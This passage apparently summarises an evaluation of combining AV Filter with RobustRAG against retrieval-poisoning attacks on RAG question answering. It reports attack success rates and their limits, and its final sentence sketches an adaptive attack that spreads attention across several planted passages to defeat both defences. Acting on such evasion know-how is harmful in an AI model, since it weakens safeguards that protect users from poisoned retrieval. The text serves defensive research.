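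Choudhary and colleagues put AV Filter in front of RobustRAG and tested the combination with three generators, three question sets and two attacks. Attack success was lower than with RobustRAG alone in all 18 cases and averaged 1.2%, compared with 31% with no defence. Multiplying the reductions that the two defences achieved separately gives an expected rate between 0.9% and 1.4%, depending on which of two sets of published results is used, so they failed together about as often as independent layers would. The comparison is rough because each case had only 100 questions and RobustRAG's own results for GPT-4o differ considerably between the two sets. The attacks also weren't designed to defeat the combination. An attacker who planted several passages that shared the attention evenly might defeat both the filter and RobustRAG's count.
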